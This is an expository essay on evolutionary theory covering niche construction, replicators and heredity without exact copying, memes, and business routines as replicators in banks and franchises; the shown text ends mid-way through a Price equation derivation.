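This result supports Dawkins's condition that benefits must return to the genes responsible, and extends it across time. Lehmann describes lasting changes to the environment as part of an individual's extended phenotype. But applying the formula requires knowing how long a dam lasts and who will live behind it, facts that niche construction theory emphasises.

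### A joint appraisal

*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) sets out where Laland and his four sceptical co-authors agreed and disagreed.

The two sides agreed on more than their earlier exchange suggests. Biologists had studied many kinds of niche construction before anyone used the term, and they can analyse all of them with standard theory. Even Laland accepted that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not make in principle. He claimed that it had led people to investigate things they would otherwise have neglected, such as time lags. The sceptics replied that anyone with a new approach could do the same by picking an unstudied area and modelling it.

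Their main example was milk. Babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but many adults can't. Alleles that let adults digest it are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. In a 1989 model by Feldman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza, as Laland and Sterelny describe it, such an allele could become common within about 300 generations only if the children of milk users nearly always became milk users themselves. A later statistical comparison of human populations found that dairy farming had spread before the alleles did.

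People learn dairy farming from one another, and there is no allele for it, so it is not an extended phenotype. But it did change which alleles were useful. The sceptics still explain this as ordinary natural selection in an environment that farming had changed, as a change of climate might have done. Laland objected that farming differs from climate because people direct it and because its extent can change along with the population it affects.

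The sceptics counted four evolutionary processes: natural selection, mutation, migration and random drift. Each changes gene frequencies directly. They thought niche construction only changes how selection acts, so adding it to the list is a category error. Laland wanted to count anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution.

They also disagreed about whether organisms tend to improve their environments. The sceptics gave the example of parasites whose competition within a host kills it sooner. Laland replied that animals whose activities usually harmed them would not survive for long, so niche construction should normally help the constructor, at least at first. He accepted that nobody had yet turned this into a general formal prediction. The sceptics' argument is stronger here, because natural selection does supply such a prediction.

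For Uller and Helantera (2017), the remaining question is whether these effects are "add-ons" to evolutionary theory or a reason to represent evolution differently. Judging by the joint appraisal, biologists can add them to standard theory without contradiction. Whether reorganising the theory around them would be better depends on how much new research each approach produces.

### Measuring selection in built environments

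Supporters of niche construction did make one prediction. Nests and burrows protect animals from extremes of temperature and weather, so selection from environments that organisms regulate should be weaker and vary less. Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, using published selection gradients from wild populations. These gradients estimate how strongly a trait such as leg length affects survival or reproduction after allowing for other traits.

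The team compiled 1,045 gradients measured in more than one year, 257 measured in more than one place, and a pooled set of 1,230. Two researchers classified the source of selection in each case as constructed, not constructed or mixed. They did this without seeing the size of the gradients, and their classifications agreed closely.

Selection clearly varied less from year to year when organisms had built or chosen the relevant part of the environment. This held whether the team counted only physical structures or also choices of habitat and food. Selection was also somewhat weaker in these cases. The evidence on differences between places was poor, and the result reversed when the team used only studies that had measured both kinds of selection.

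Purely constructed cases supplied only 48 of the 1,045 gradients in the comparison between years, and these came from three studies of three species. The comparison therefore relied mostly on 463 mixed cases, and Clark and colleagues call the analysis provisional. New kinds of construction might make selection stronger instead of weaker, but Clark and colleagues found only eight gradients for them, which was too few to analyse.

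Even a much larger study of this kind would not settle the dispute of 2004, because a biologist who thinks of nests as extended phenotypes would also expect a warm nest to protect the chicks from cold years. The results suggest that it is worth recording whether organisms made the environment in which selection acts, but they don't show whether niche construction should be called an evolutionary process.

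### Observations that could favour one account

Dawkins's account of the dam includes a claim about who benefits. If selection has shaped dams partly for their later benefits, beavers should invest more in lasting dams where their descendants tend to stay on the lake, and less where strangers soon take over. If investment doesn't vary this way, the immediate benefits to the builders are probably enough to explain the dams, and the lake's later effects would be by-products, like the earthworms' soil.

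The claim about ecological inheritance needs different evidence. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) sets out three criteria: an organism must change the environment, the change must alter selection on that organism or another, and some population must evolve in response. Beavers easily meet the first. To test the others, researchers could compare beavers on long-dammed streams with beavers on streams where dams keep washing away. If selection on swimming or disease resistance were the same in both groups, the lake would matter much less to beaver evolution than Laland and his colleagues suppose.

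Microbes would allow a quicker test, because experimenters can add or remove the substances microbes release. In the two-gene example, A was most common in generation 37, eight generations after the last builders. A result like that would count against any model that considered only the builders alive at the time, but Dawkins could treat the leftover resource as part of the environment and predict the same frequencies.

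At that point the two accounts describe the same facts in different terms. One side would say that natural selection favoured A in an environment that earlier animals had changed, and the other would say that natural selection and niche construction together directed the evolution of A.

Neither side treats the lake as a replicator like a gene. Laland and Sterelny accept that ecological inheritance is not a high-fidelity copying system. If a flood breaks a dam, the next beavers on the lake inherit the gap, but a dam their young build downstream will not have a gap in the same place.

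## Symbionts, burrows and blended traits: selection without exact copies

Beavers leave their young a lake without copying it, but parents also pass on things outside their own DNA that behave much more like genes. Aphids live on plant sap, which is short of several amino acids they need, and bacteria inside their bodies make up the shortage. Mothers pass these bacteria to their young, so if a mother's bacteria mutate, her daughters can inherit the mutation without any change in the aphids' own DNA.

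The bacteria have DNA too, so they stretch the idea of a replicator only a little, but learned birdsong stretches it further. In many species, a young bird learns its song by hearing adults nearby. The sound leaves a lasting change in its brain that later lets it sing the song itself. Godfrey-Smith points out that a change at either stage can pass to the next bird, whether an adult sings a note wrongly or a learner misremembers it. He considers such songs good candidates for replicators, though less clear-cut than genes because each variant alternates between two physical forms.

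Burrows are harder to classify. Oldfield mice dig new burrows to the usual design of their species, and their genes account for much of that design. But suppose a family uses one burrow with an unusually deep chamber for many generations. The grandchildren live with the same deep chamber, which nobody has copied. The deep chamber would be copied only if young animals that moved away dug deep chambers *because* they had grown up with one. Birds that imprint on their nest site come closer to this, since they later look for a nest site like the one where they hatched.

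### The extended replicator

In 1996 Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed that some nests, burrows, songs and inherited microbes are replicators alongside genes. They called the idea the "extended replicator", echoing Dawkins's extended phenotype. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Dawkins would describe burrows in terms of selfish genes for burrowing, while they would describe the burrows themselves as selfish.

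They needed a condition based on function to exclude other things that recur in every generation. In biology, a part's function is usually what selection has favoured it for doing, so a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. On their account, one thing is a copy of another only if it comes from a process whose function is to conserve function, so that the new thing does the same job as the old one. The copies must also give rise to further copies. DNA copying meets this condition, and song learning plausibly does. Puddles don't meet it. A puddle can wear a hollow in the ground where another forms after the next rain, but selection has never favoured anything for making puddles alike.

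Godfrey-Smith thinks this condition is too strong. The machinery that copies DNA must have evolved from something cruder. If evolution needs replicators, and replicators need copying machinery that selection has already shaped, evolution could never have begun. Sterelny replied in correspondence that early evolution did not need replicators. That avoids the problem, but it also gives up the claim that selection always requires replicators.

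Godfrey-Smith's own definition, which does not mention function, is that one thing is a "replicate" of another if the two are similar in the relevant respects and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that is responsible for the similarity. Photocopied pages and learned songs qualify. A child's thumbs are not replicates of a parent's, because a parent who loses a thumb still has children with two.

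### Developmental systems theory

Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray went further than Sterelny and his colleagues. Their developmental systems theory treats genes as one of many resources an organism needs to develop. An aphid also needs its mother's cell machinery, its bacteria, a suitable plant and a tolerable temperature, and in this theory none of these resources, including genes, has a privileged role. According to James Griesemer's *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, a central aim of the theory is to explain why organisms keep the same form across generations without appealing to a genetic blueprint. Griffiths and Gray answered in 1994 that the whole life cycle replicates.

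This works fairly well for an aphid reproducing without sex, whose daughters go through much the same cycle as she did. It works badly for moths, because each moth's life cycle starts from a new combination of two parents' genes and never occurs again. That was Dawkins's first reason for denying that moths are replicators. Griffiths and Gray also allowed a looser sense, in which any part of the cycle that reliably recurs is a replicator. But thumbs, stomachs and leaves would then count as replicators, and Godfrey-Smith thinks that makes the concept too broad to be useful.

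He responds by separating two things that biologists want to explain. One is how a new generation of complicated animals comes to exist, and he agrees that the whole life cycle is the right thing to study for this. The other is why differences between parents reappear as differences between their offspring. Replicators help explain that, as the allele for dark wings does in moths.

But replicators may not be the only explanation of inherited differences. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism that uses its DNA to make proteins, breaks the DNA down, and later rebuilds it from the proteins. We could still call the DNA a replicator, just as we could a song that exists only in a bird's brain over the winter. But if we add more changes of form and more outside influences at each step, it becomes harder to identify any one thing that explains why offspring resemble their parents. The life cycle as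 a whole could still pass on differences, and selection could act on them.

### Lewontin's conditions with poor copying

Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in reproductive success, and heredity) do not require exact copies. In a 1980 version, quoted in Nanay's *Replication without replicators* (2009), heredity means only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Lewontin considered each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

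None of them requires copying. Heredity needs only a correlation between parents and offspring, which can be weak and can have any cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of asexual creatures that come in two sizes, 0.75 and 1. The smaller creatures have three offspring each and the larger have four. The table shows two ways the offspring might turn out.

| Inheritance | Offspring of size 0.75 | Offspring of size 1 | Heritability |
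|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8, 0.8, 0.95 (average 0.85) | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 (average 0.9) | 0.2 |
| Accurate on average | 0.5, 0.75, 1 (average 0.75) | 0.75, 0.75, 1.25, 1.25 (average 1) | 1 |

Heritability, written h², is the slope of the line relating offspring size to parent size. In the first row, the parents differ by 0.25 and their offspring differ by 0.05 on average, so h² = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Only two of the seven offspring are the same size as their parent.

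With equal numbers of each type of parent, the parents' average size is 0.875. The offspring's average is (3 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.9) / 7, or about 0.879. The average size has risen slightly because larger parents had more offspring, although nothing copied size faithfully.

The breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the results of selection, gives the same answer:

R = h²S.

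R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is how far the average shifts when we count each parent once per offspring. Here that weighted average is (3 × 0.75 + 4 × 1) / 7, or 0.893, so S is about 0.018. Multiplying S by 0.2 gives a change of 0.0036, which takes the average from 0.875 to 0.879.

The second row shows that even a heritability of 1 doesn't require exact copies. Only one of the seven offspring matches its parent, but the errors cancel out within each family, so the average rises by 0.018, as it would with perfect copying.

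Nanay mentions a similar effect in real animals. Large mothers often lay eggs with larger food reserves, which produce large offspring that do better than smaller rivals. This advantage need not come from genetic differences. Godfrey-Smith concludes from cases like this that selection with replicators is a special case of selection with heredity, though a very important one, since nearly all inheritance on earth involves DNA or RNA.

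### Copying a property instead of a thing

Nanay tries to defend the claim that selection requires replication by arguing that properties can replicate. Suppose rich people are more likely to survive because a vaccine is expensive, and they leave their money to their children. Wealth could then spread by selection, though no gene or other replicator passes it from parent to child. Nanay says the property of being rich replicates here. A child's wealth counts as similar to the parent's if the two are closer than the wealth of two people picked at random, and the parent's wealth causes this similarity.

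Nanay distinguishes replication in this sense from heredity. Blue eyes are heritable, he argues, but they don't replicate, because a father's blue eyes don't cause his child's eyes to be blue; genes cause both. The distinction is real, but the new definition drops Hull's requirement that something pass on its structure "largely intact". Nanay accepts that on this view replicators, in the original sense, don't exist. So he and Godfrey-Smith agree that selection can work without faithful copies of any particular thing, and disagree mainly about whether to keep the word "replication".

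### Blending inheritance

Before biologists understood genes, many thought that two parents' traits blended in their offspring like paint. If a parent of size 0.75 mated with one of size 1, all their young would be about 0.875. Blending easily satisfies Lewontin's condition, because each offspring matches the average of its parents, so heritability measured against that average is 1.

Blending destroys variation. If parents pair at random and each offspring is the average of its two parents, each generation has half the variance of the one before, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. *Selection without replicators*, by Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, draws on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 discussion of this problem. Selection could still operate under blending, but only if new variation appeared at a far higher rate than ordinary inheritance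 requires.

Genes avoid the problem because their effects can blend in a body without the genes blending. A moth with one dark and one pale allele might have wings of an intermediate colour, but it would still pass on either the dark allele or the pale one to each offspring. Fully dark wings can therefore disappear in one generation and reappear in a later one. This is a good reason to expect replicators wherever selection has gone on for a long time, but it doesn't make them necessary for selection in any single generation.

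### Reproducers and scaffolding

Griesemer thinks biologists should start from reproduction instead of copying. A reproducer, in his sense, makes offspring partly out of its own material, and the offspring must develop before they can do the same. A hen's egg was once part of the hen, whereas a photocopy contains none of the original page's paper. In a scheme he published with William Wimsatt, replication is a specialised form of reproduction that appears only after organisms have evolved a coding system for development.

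This account restores development, which most talk of replicators leaves out. But its demand that parents and offspring share material seems too strict. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the retrovirus, whose RNA genome is the template for DNA, which is then the template for new RNA. The new virus also gets a new coat, so it need not contain any material from the old one. It still inherits the old one's sequence, and retroviruses evolve by selection. Griesemer has replied that critics read too much into the requirement, and that his main concern is that parents cause their offspring. That makes it less clear how his view differs from other accounts of heredity.

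In 2022, the philosophers Veigl, Suarez and Stencel loosened the idea much further by proposing the "reconstitutor", a structure that reappears in each generation, whatever the cause. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that biologists would find it hard to predict how such structures will evolve without knowing what passes from one generation to the next.

Godfrey-Smith (2009) divided reproducers by how much of the work of reproduction they do themselves. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own machinery. A collective reproducer has parts that can also reproduce, such as the cells of an animal. A scaffolded reproducer relies on something else to reproduce it, or is part of a larger thing that reproduces. Viruses and chromosomes are scaffolded, and so was the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes, which depended on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied.

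Something that depends on outside machinery to be copied can still evolve by selection, but the dependence affects what can change the copying process. A virus, for example, can't alter its host's enzymes as directly as a bacterium can alter its own.

### Selection before replicators

If selection doesn't need replicators, it may have produced them. The simplest version of this idea involves no reproduction. A pool might start with 100 sturdy droplets and 100 fragile ones. Each day, a tenth of the sturdy droplets and half of the fragile ones burst. After five days, about 59 sturdy droplets and 3 fragile ones remain. The sturdy share has risen from 50 to 95 percent, but the population is dying out.

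Now suppose that droplets bud off just enough new ones to replace those that burst, and that each new droplet is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile, whatever its parent was. Heritability is then zero. The population still settles at about 167 sturdy droplets and 33 fragile ones, because the sturdy ones accumulate. In this model, sturdiness becomes common because individual droplets persist, whereas traits in moths become common because offspring inherit them.

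Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, used computer models of individuals to show that selection can occur with neither reproduction nor heredity, and that both can then evolve through mutation and selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, populations that begin without heritability tend towards replication once small random mutations can raise or lower the fidelity of inheritance. The droplet example suggests why. If a mutation makes buds more likely to resemble their parent, a sturdy droplet with that mutation produces more sturdy buds. These survive, and any that inherit the mutation produce more sturdy buds in turn. A fragile droplet with the same mutation produces fragile buds, which soon burst. Fidelity therefore spreads along with the traits that help droplets survive, provided that the tendency to copy well is itself at least partly heritable.

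It is disputed whether the earliest stages count as natural selection, since they lack heredity. A theory can include them and still use Hull's terms. In *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, Papale and Doolittle (2024) start from Hull's interactor and replicator to develop a wider account of what selection can explain.

Wilkins and colleagues propose a chemical version that starts with a hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps to make more of itself and of the next. Molecule A helps form B, B helps form C, and C helps form A. The copying is inexact, so many slightly different rings form from the same raw materials. Those that are more stable or use energy better become more common.

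At first no molecule in the ring is more like a gene than any other. Wilkins and colleagues compare the molecules on efficiency, similarity and stability, which roughly match Dawkins's fecundity, fidelity and longevity. They expect selection to favour rings whose members specialise, with a few molecules becoming very stable and accurately reproduced while the others become versatile at capturing energy. The stable molecules would be on the way to becoming genes. If so, selection produced high fidelity, and Eigen's error threshold would have limited each step towards it.

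This is a general scheme, not an account of a known reaction. Wilkins and colleagues do not think the rings had to be in separate compartments at this stage, and they describe droplets that each hold one ring as a later step. But if a good version of A drifts freely through the pool, it helps every version of B, including those from worse rings. The caterpillar virus and the beaver lake raise a similar difficulty. Selection for the best ring would work much better once each ring had its own droplet.

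### What faithful copying adds

Defenders of replicators have replied that evolution with poor copying is not a pure case of natural selection, because other processes also change the population. In the weak-inheritance case with two sizes of creature, differences in the number of offspring alone would have raised the average size by 0.018. But the small parents' offspring were larger than their parents and the large parents' offspring were smaller, which lowered the average by 0.014 and left a net increase of 0.0036. This difference between parents and offspring resembles mutation, since selection did not produce it.

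On this reading, Dawkins and Hull describe what selection would do by itself, while Lewontin describes what happens in a population where other processes also act. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the two approaches need not conflict. That seems right, but reconciling them this way means dropping the stronger claim that selection requires replicators.

A better argument for replicators concerns adaptation over many generations. Suppose something always pulls offspring back towards a size of 0.875, while selection raises the average size by 0.018 each generation. With a heritability of 0.2, only a fifth of the accumulated gain survives each time, so the average can't exceed 0.8795 however long selection continues. With perfect copying, creatures of size 1 would make up about 95 percent of the population after ten generations.

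Low heritability doesn't always have this effect. In farm animals, offspring usually fall back towards the average of their parents' *generation*, not towards a fixed size. Breeders can therefore keep improving a trait whose heritability is only 0.2, because the alleles they have selected stay in the herd even though each animal's size is a poor guide to its offspring's. We can't predict how far selection can change a trait from its heritability in one generation, because the result depends on whether something underlying the trait, such as alleles, preserves the gains.

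John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished replicators that can exist in only a few heritable forms from those with an indefinitely large number. Joyce's paired RNA enzymes, which have 144 combinations, belong to the limited kind. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that evolution could keep producing new things only with the unlimited kind, and they suggested cautiously that nucleic acids might be the only chemical system of that kind. The only comparable system they could find was human language.

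### How finely to describe a copy

No two physical objects are identical in every detail, so whether one counts as a copy of another depends on how finely we describe them. This is the problem of grain. In the weak-inheritance example, two of the seven offspring match their parent's exact size. If we call everything below 0.9 "small" and everything else "large", four of the seven match, so the fidelity doubles without any change in the creatures.

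For DNA, there is a natural level of detail for deciding what counts as a copy, because the cell's machinery distinguishes A from G but mostly ignores smaller differences between one molecule of A and another. Even so, the answer can depend on what we are interested in. Most of the hammerhead RNAs in Papastavrou's experiment differed from the original in at least one letter, but many still cut RNA, and those would count as copies if we described the molecules by whether they cut.

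Memes have no such stopping place. The blog essay *dreams of memes and replicator machines* argues that the examples meme theorists used were not digital in any meaningful sense, because they were not made of discrete units like the letters of DNA. One of Dawkins's examples was wearing a baseball cap backwards. Imitators copy this perfectly if the meme is just "cap on backwards", but hardly anyone does if it includes the angle of the cap and the amount of hair showing.

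Daniel Dennett and Maarten Boudry have defended the coarser kind of description. Using one is reasonable if people imitate the cap because of its coarse features and the finer ones have no effect, but this has to be shown in each case. If a theorist chooses the description afterwards so that the copies match, the claim that memes replicate becomes true by definition and does not explain why they spread.

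Some objections to memes set too high a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics compare real culture, with its vague boundaries, to an idealised picture of genes, although genes also vary in size and depend on their surroundings. Memes also don't need chromosomes or rival alleles at a fixed locus, since life evolved without the machinery of sexual inheritance for at least half of its history. Even so, researchers have largely abandoned memetics, though some of its ideas survive in theories of how genes and culture evolve together.

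A more serious objection is that people often arrive at the same result without copying it closely. The anthropologist Scott Atran has argued that memes are points towards which culture tends, not replicators. Suppose a child hears a muddled version of a well-known fairy tale and retells it with the usual ending, because that ending makes more sense. The new version resembles the standard tale, but not because of the version the child heard. Changes to such a story tend to disappear in the retelling, just as gains in size disappear in creatures whose offspring always return to 0.875. Godfrey-Smith accepts that some cultural replicators exist, but suspects that they are rare or mostly involve photocopiers.

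## Bank branches and franchises: routines as replicators and firms as interactors

Businesses often copy their own practices on purpose, and some record how well the copies do. A company with a profitable coffee shop opens another and tries to run it the same way, with the same drinks, training and suppliers. People do the copying, as they do with fairy tales, but a head office compares the result with the original. Chains of shops and bank branches are therefore a good place to look for cultural replicators.

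A routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of action in an organisation, such as the steps a bank's staff follow to approve a loan. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that routines play the part in economic change that genes play in biology.

### Nelson and Winter's proposal

The idea grew out of an argument about whether firms maximise profit. Economists usually assume that they do, and in 1953 Milton Friedman defended this assumption by appealing to natural selection. He argued that firms that come close to maximising profit survive and grow, whatever their managers think they are doing. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls examining this claim in a doctoral dissertation, using simple models of an industry. Friedman's conclusion turned out to depend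 on several unstated assumptions.

Competition can spread a profitable behavior only if something in the firm preserves it from one year to the next. Suppose a bakery sets its prices at random each year, happens to choose very profitable ones, and uses the money to open a second shop. If it chooses at random again the next year, the bakery is bigger, but good pricing is no more common than before.

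In Nelson and Winter's theory, routines play the role that genes play in biology. Routines persist and determine what a firm can do. A firm that builds a second plant uses many of the same routines there, so routines are heritable in a loose sense. Firms with better routines tend to grow, which makes those routines more important in the industry. New routines come from search, in which a firm with poor profits tries new methods or imitates a competitor. Search supplies variation, as mutation does in biology.

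A routine depends on people's habits as well as on any written instructions. Each person's habits trigger someone else's, as when one clerk finishes a form and another then checks the customer's credit. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, point out that a firm's routines still exist over the weekend, when nobody is at work. Routines also survive changes of staff, because newcomers can learn the required habits. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore define a routine as an organisation's *disposition* to act in a certain way, and treat the actions as its effects.

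### Why firms copy routines exactly

Companies that grow by opening many similar outlets operate in more than 60 industries, including hotels, tax advice and wood restoration. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) argues that such a company first spends time finding out what works and refining it, and only then settles on a business model and copies it on a large scale. This contradicts the common view that these companies just exploit a simple formula.

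At that point, the company has what they call a "template", a working example, such as a successful shop, that people can visit and imitate. It also has part of what they call the "Arrow core", named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, which is the knowledge of which features are worth copying and how to reproduce them. A company never has all of this knowledge, so it can't be sure which features it could safely leave out.

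One response is to copy everything. Intel used the same paint on the walls of all its chip plants to keep manufacturing defects down, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*. The paint may well make no difference, but testing every feature of a plant would cost more than copying them all. An exact copy also makes faults easier to diagnose, because if a new plant does worse than the old one, engineers can look for whatever differs between them. But a firm that copies its template exactly has to put off changes that might suit the new location better (D'Adderio, 2014).

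### Banc One's conversions

Winter and Szulanski's banking example is Banc One, an Ohio company that bought banks in Wisconsin, Indiana, Kentucky, Texas and Arizona from the mid-1980s. Bourgeois (2012), in *Banc One's Halcyon Days of Merger Integration*, reports that it ranked first among the 25 largest US banks in 1992 and treated acquisitions as an ongoing line of business. After buying a bank, Banc One converted it by moving its accounts to Banc One's own computer systems and teaching its staff Banc One's products and procedures.

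A new coffee shop starts with no routines, but an acquired bank already has some, which the acquirer replaces with its own during conversion. The buildings, customers and many of the staff stay. The converted bank resembles the caterpillar infected with a virus, whose body survives for a time but now spreads the virus's genes.

Other research suggests that American banks often did this to the banks they bought. Craig and dos Santos, in *Performance and Asset Management Effects of Bank Acquisitions* (1996), found that an acquired bank changed in so many ways that it became "a replica of the acquirer". Zollo, in *Strategies or Routines?*, found that banks that had written down more of what they learned from earlier acquisitions integrated newly acquired banks more fully and were more likely to replace those banks' top managers. Banks also tended to repeat their earlier decisions about how to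 handle an acquisition, whatever the new bank was like, so the procedure for copying routines had itself become a routine.

However, the copying at Banc One was far from perfect. American Banker's *Pulling Things Together* reported that when the company had more than 1,200 offices in a dozen states, it had no standard operating practices across its markets and ran seven different deposit systems. It had bought banks faster than it had standardized them. A company can be very good at acquiring outlets, which is a kind of fecundity, without much copying fidelity.

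### Franchises that departed from the template

Testing whether faithful copying helps an outlet survive requires many outlets and a known template. Winter, Szulanski, Dimo Ringov and Robert Jensen found both in a large American franchise that sells business services, office supplies and photocopying. In a franchise, an independent owner pays to run an outlet under the company's name and by its methods. The team presented its results at a conference in 2007 and published *Reproducing Knowledge* in 2012.

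The data covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed in that period. These had lasted 3.4 years on average, and none more than seven. The company's template included a recommended mix of 12 products and services. The most important was supposed to bring in 36 percent of an outlet's revenue and the least important 2 percent. The company trained new owners to reproduce this mix, which had worked at the original shop and elsewhere.

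Winter and his colleagues measured how far each outlet's revenue departed from the recommended mix. After allowing for size, earlier growth, changes of ownership and nearby competitors, they conservatively estimated that an outlet was twice as likely to fail if its mix was one standard deviation (a measure of how much outlets typically differ) further from the recommended one. The same was true of outlets whose share of revenue from products not on the list was one standard deviation higher.

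Only about 4.5 percent of the outlets closed during the study, so most of the unusual ones stayed in business even with a doubled risk of closing. The result is still surprising, because owners know their neighbourhoods and many managers believe local adaptation helps.

An outlet can depart from the mix without making a copying error. One near a university may sell more photocopies because its customers are different, even if it follows the company's routines perfectly. Revenue from unlisted products is better evidence of copying error, since an owner has to decide to stock them. But an owner whose shop is already failing may try new products out of desperation, so the failure would have caused the departure. Allowing for earlier growth reduces this problem but may not remove it. The team also lacked cost figures, so it could not say which mix brought the most profit.

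The explanation in MIT Sloan Management Review is that small changes can disturb routines that the rest of the business depends on. An owner who adds a new service may have to recruit different people and train them differently. Because nobody knows exactly which activities make the outlet profitable, the owner may damage one of them by accident.

In *Growing through copying*, Szulanski and Jensen (2008) studied how a franchise's methods spread to 23 countries. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* summarises the finding: networks that copied the business plan exactly tended to grow, while early adaptation to local conditions could hold back growth for several years. The finding concerns franchising, where the company has already tested its template, so it doesn't suggest that a business should faithfully copy a poor one.

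Head office controls much of this copying through its training and contracts, but not all of it. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* gives several reasons why outlets come to differ. Owners may adapt to local conditions, and routines may drift unintentionally. Outlets may also diverge as a side effect of trying to copy something that works elsewhere.

### Firms as interactors

If routines are replicators, there must also be an interactor, something that interacts with its environment as a single unit and so affects which routines spread. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that this is normally the firm. They begin one level lower, with habits, for which the interactor is the individual person. A habit passes from one person to another when the second sees the first's behaviour and repeats it until it becomes habitual. The two people then behave similarly, though their brain states may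 differ.

Routines need a group, and pass between groups when employees change jobs, consultants give advice or managers imitate a rival. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that routines are less durable than genes and are copied less accurately, but think they are durable and accurately copied enough to count as replicators.

They then try to make Hull's phrase "cohesive whole" precise. Suppose that w is a possible interactor, R is the set of replicators that belong to it, and ε is a small positive number. In a given environment, w must meet four conditions:

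1. If w perishes, each replicator in R perishes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. Each replicator in R is part of w and interacts with the outside world through it.
3. If w perishes, any replicator or interactor outside R has a probability below ε of perishing too. The reverse also holds.
4. The properties of w determine how many successors the replicators in R can expect to have.

A bank seems to meet the conditions for an interactor. If it goes bankrupt, its particular routines disappear with it, although similar ones may survive at other banks. Its staff's habits and genes are not in R, because they outlive the bank. Its competitors usually survive its bankruptcy too. Profitable banks expand, and others imitate them, so a bank's success affects how common its routines become. A loan team within the bank usually fails the third condition, because it breaks up if the bank closes.

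The third condition seems too strict. It would exclude sperm still inside a male mouse, because they die if he dies, yet Hodgson and Knudsen themselves cite sperm and eggs among Hull's examples of interactors. A franchise chain can survive the closure of an outlet, as in the closures Winter's team studied, but many outlets would probably close if the chain collapsed. The condition would then exclude those outlets, which is odd because their owners run them as separate firms. Hull's looser definition allows both outlets and chains to be interactors, just as it allows both sperm cells and mice to be.

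Mergers are difficult for the opposite reason. A mouse stops being an interactor when a cat eats it, but a company's teams and routines may continue after another company buys it. Hodgson and Knudsen compare the bought company to Jonah, alive inside the whale, and prefer not to count a merger as a death. They add that routines seldom survive a merger intact, and that acquisitions tend to work better when the buyer takes over a relatively small company and replaces its culture. At Banc One, then, routines could disappear even though the bank that had used them stayed in business. The first condition covers routines that disappear with their firm, but not this kind of selection, in which a manager replaces one routine with another.

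### The generative replicator

Many definitions of the replicator are broad enough to include photocopies, nests and burrows. In *Generative Replication and the Evolution of Complexity* (2010), the economists Hodgson and Knudsen propose a narrower class, "generative replicators", which can make an evolving population more complex. Their example is a story about a British gun crew in the Second World War.

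The army had mounted some old light guns on trucks to defend the coast, and experts wanted to know why the crews fired so slowly. They noticed that before each shot the crew stood to attention until the gun had gone off. Nobody could explain it until an old colonel watched and said, "I have it. They are holding the horses." The gun dated from the Boer War, when horses pulled it and somebody had to stop them from bolting. Each new generation of soldiers had learned the pause in drill, long after the horses had gone.

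A generative replicator has to meet four conditions. One is causal implication, which means that the particular copy would not have existed without the source. For example, later crews would not have paused if earlier ones had not.

Similarity requires the copy to resemble the source in the mechanism that produces its effects, and to be able to replicate in turn. Errors in the mechanism must also pass to the copy with some accuracy. Each crew could train the next, and passed on the pause even though it no longer had a use.

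Information transfer means that the copy gets this mechanism from that same source. If soldiers invented the pause themselves, their routine would not be a copy of the old one, however similar it looked.

The final condition is new, and requires a "conditional generative mechanism". The replicator must be a material thing that responds to signals from its surroundings by producing further instructions, which guide the interactor's development. The gun's readiness to fire was such a signal, and the crew's trained habits produced the pause in response.

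The word "development" fits a gun crew awkwardly, but it suits a franchise better because a new outlet grows up around the routines its staff learn. A photocopy of the franchise manual fails the last condition, since paper doesn't respond to a shortage of stock or an angry customer. In Hodgson and Knudsen's view, ideas don't qualify either because they are not material, but people's trained habits, and the routines built from them, can.

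The two economists used a computer model to test whether such replicators increase complexity. The model is a ring of cells, each with a value of 0 or 1. Each cell has a rule that determines its new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. For example, one rule gives 0 if all three values are the same and 1 otherwise. At each step the computer applies the rules and then copies them.

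In a read error, a cell misreads its neighbours and gets the wrong value, but its rule stays intact. In a copy error, the rule changes, and later copies inherit the change. Complexity here means the amount of information that the rules hold about their environment. The population approached the greatest possible complexity only if copy errors were rare, but it could tolerate quite a lot of read error.

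This agrees with Eigen's result for RNA, in which errors overwhelm selection if copying is too inaccurate. The model gives a reason to expect that complex organisations need to copy routines faithfully, but it uses no data from firms and partly defines fitness as the stability of a cell's value.

### The Price equation

An industry can become more productive because better firms take market share from worse ones, or because firms improve. The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two effects in any population. Suppose two firms each have half of the market, and productivity is the value each produces per hour of work.

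| Firm | Share before | Share after | Productivity before | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 9.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | 7 |

Average productivity, weighted by the firms' shares, rises from 8 to 8.5. Let q be a firm's share and z its productivity, and let q′ and z′ be their later values. The change in the average is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z gives

change in average = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z).

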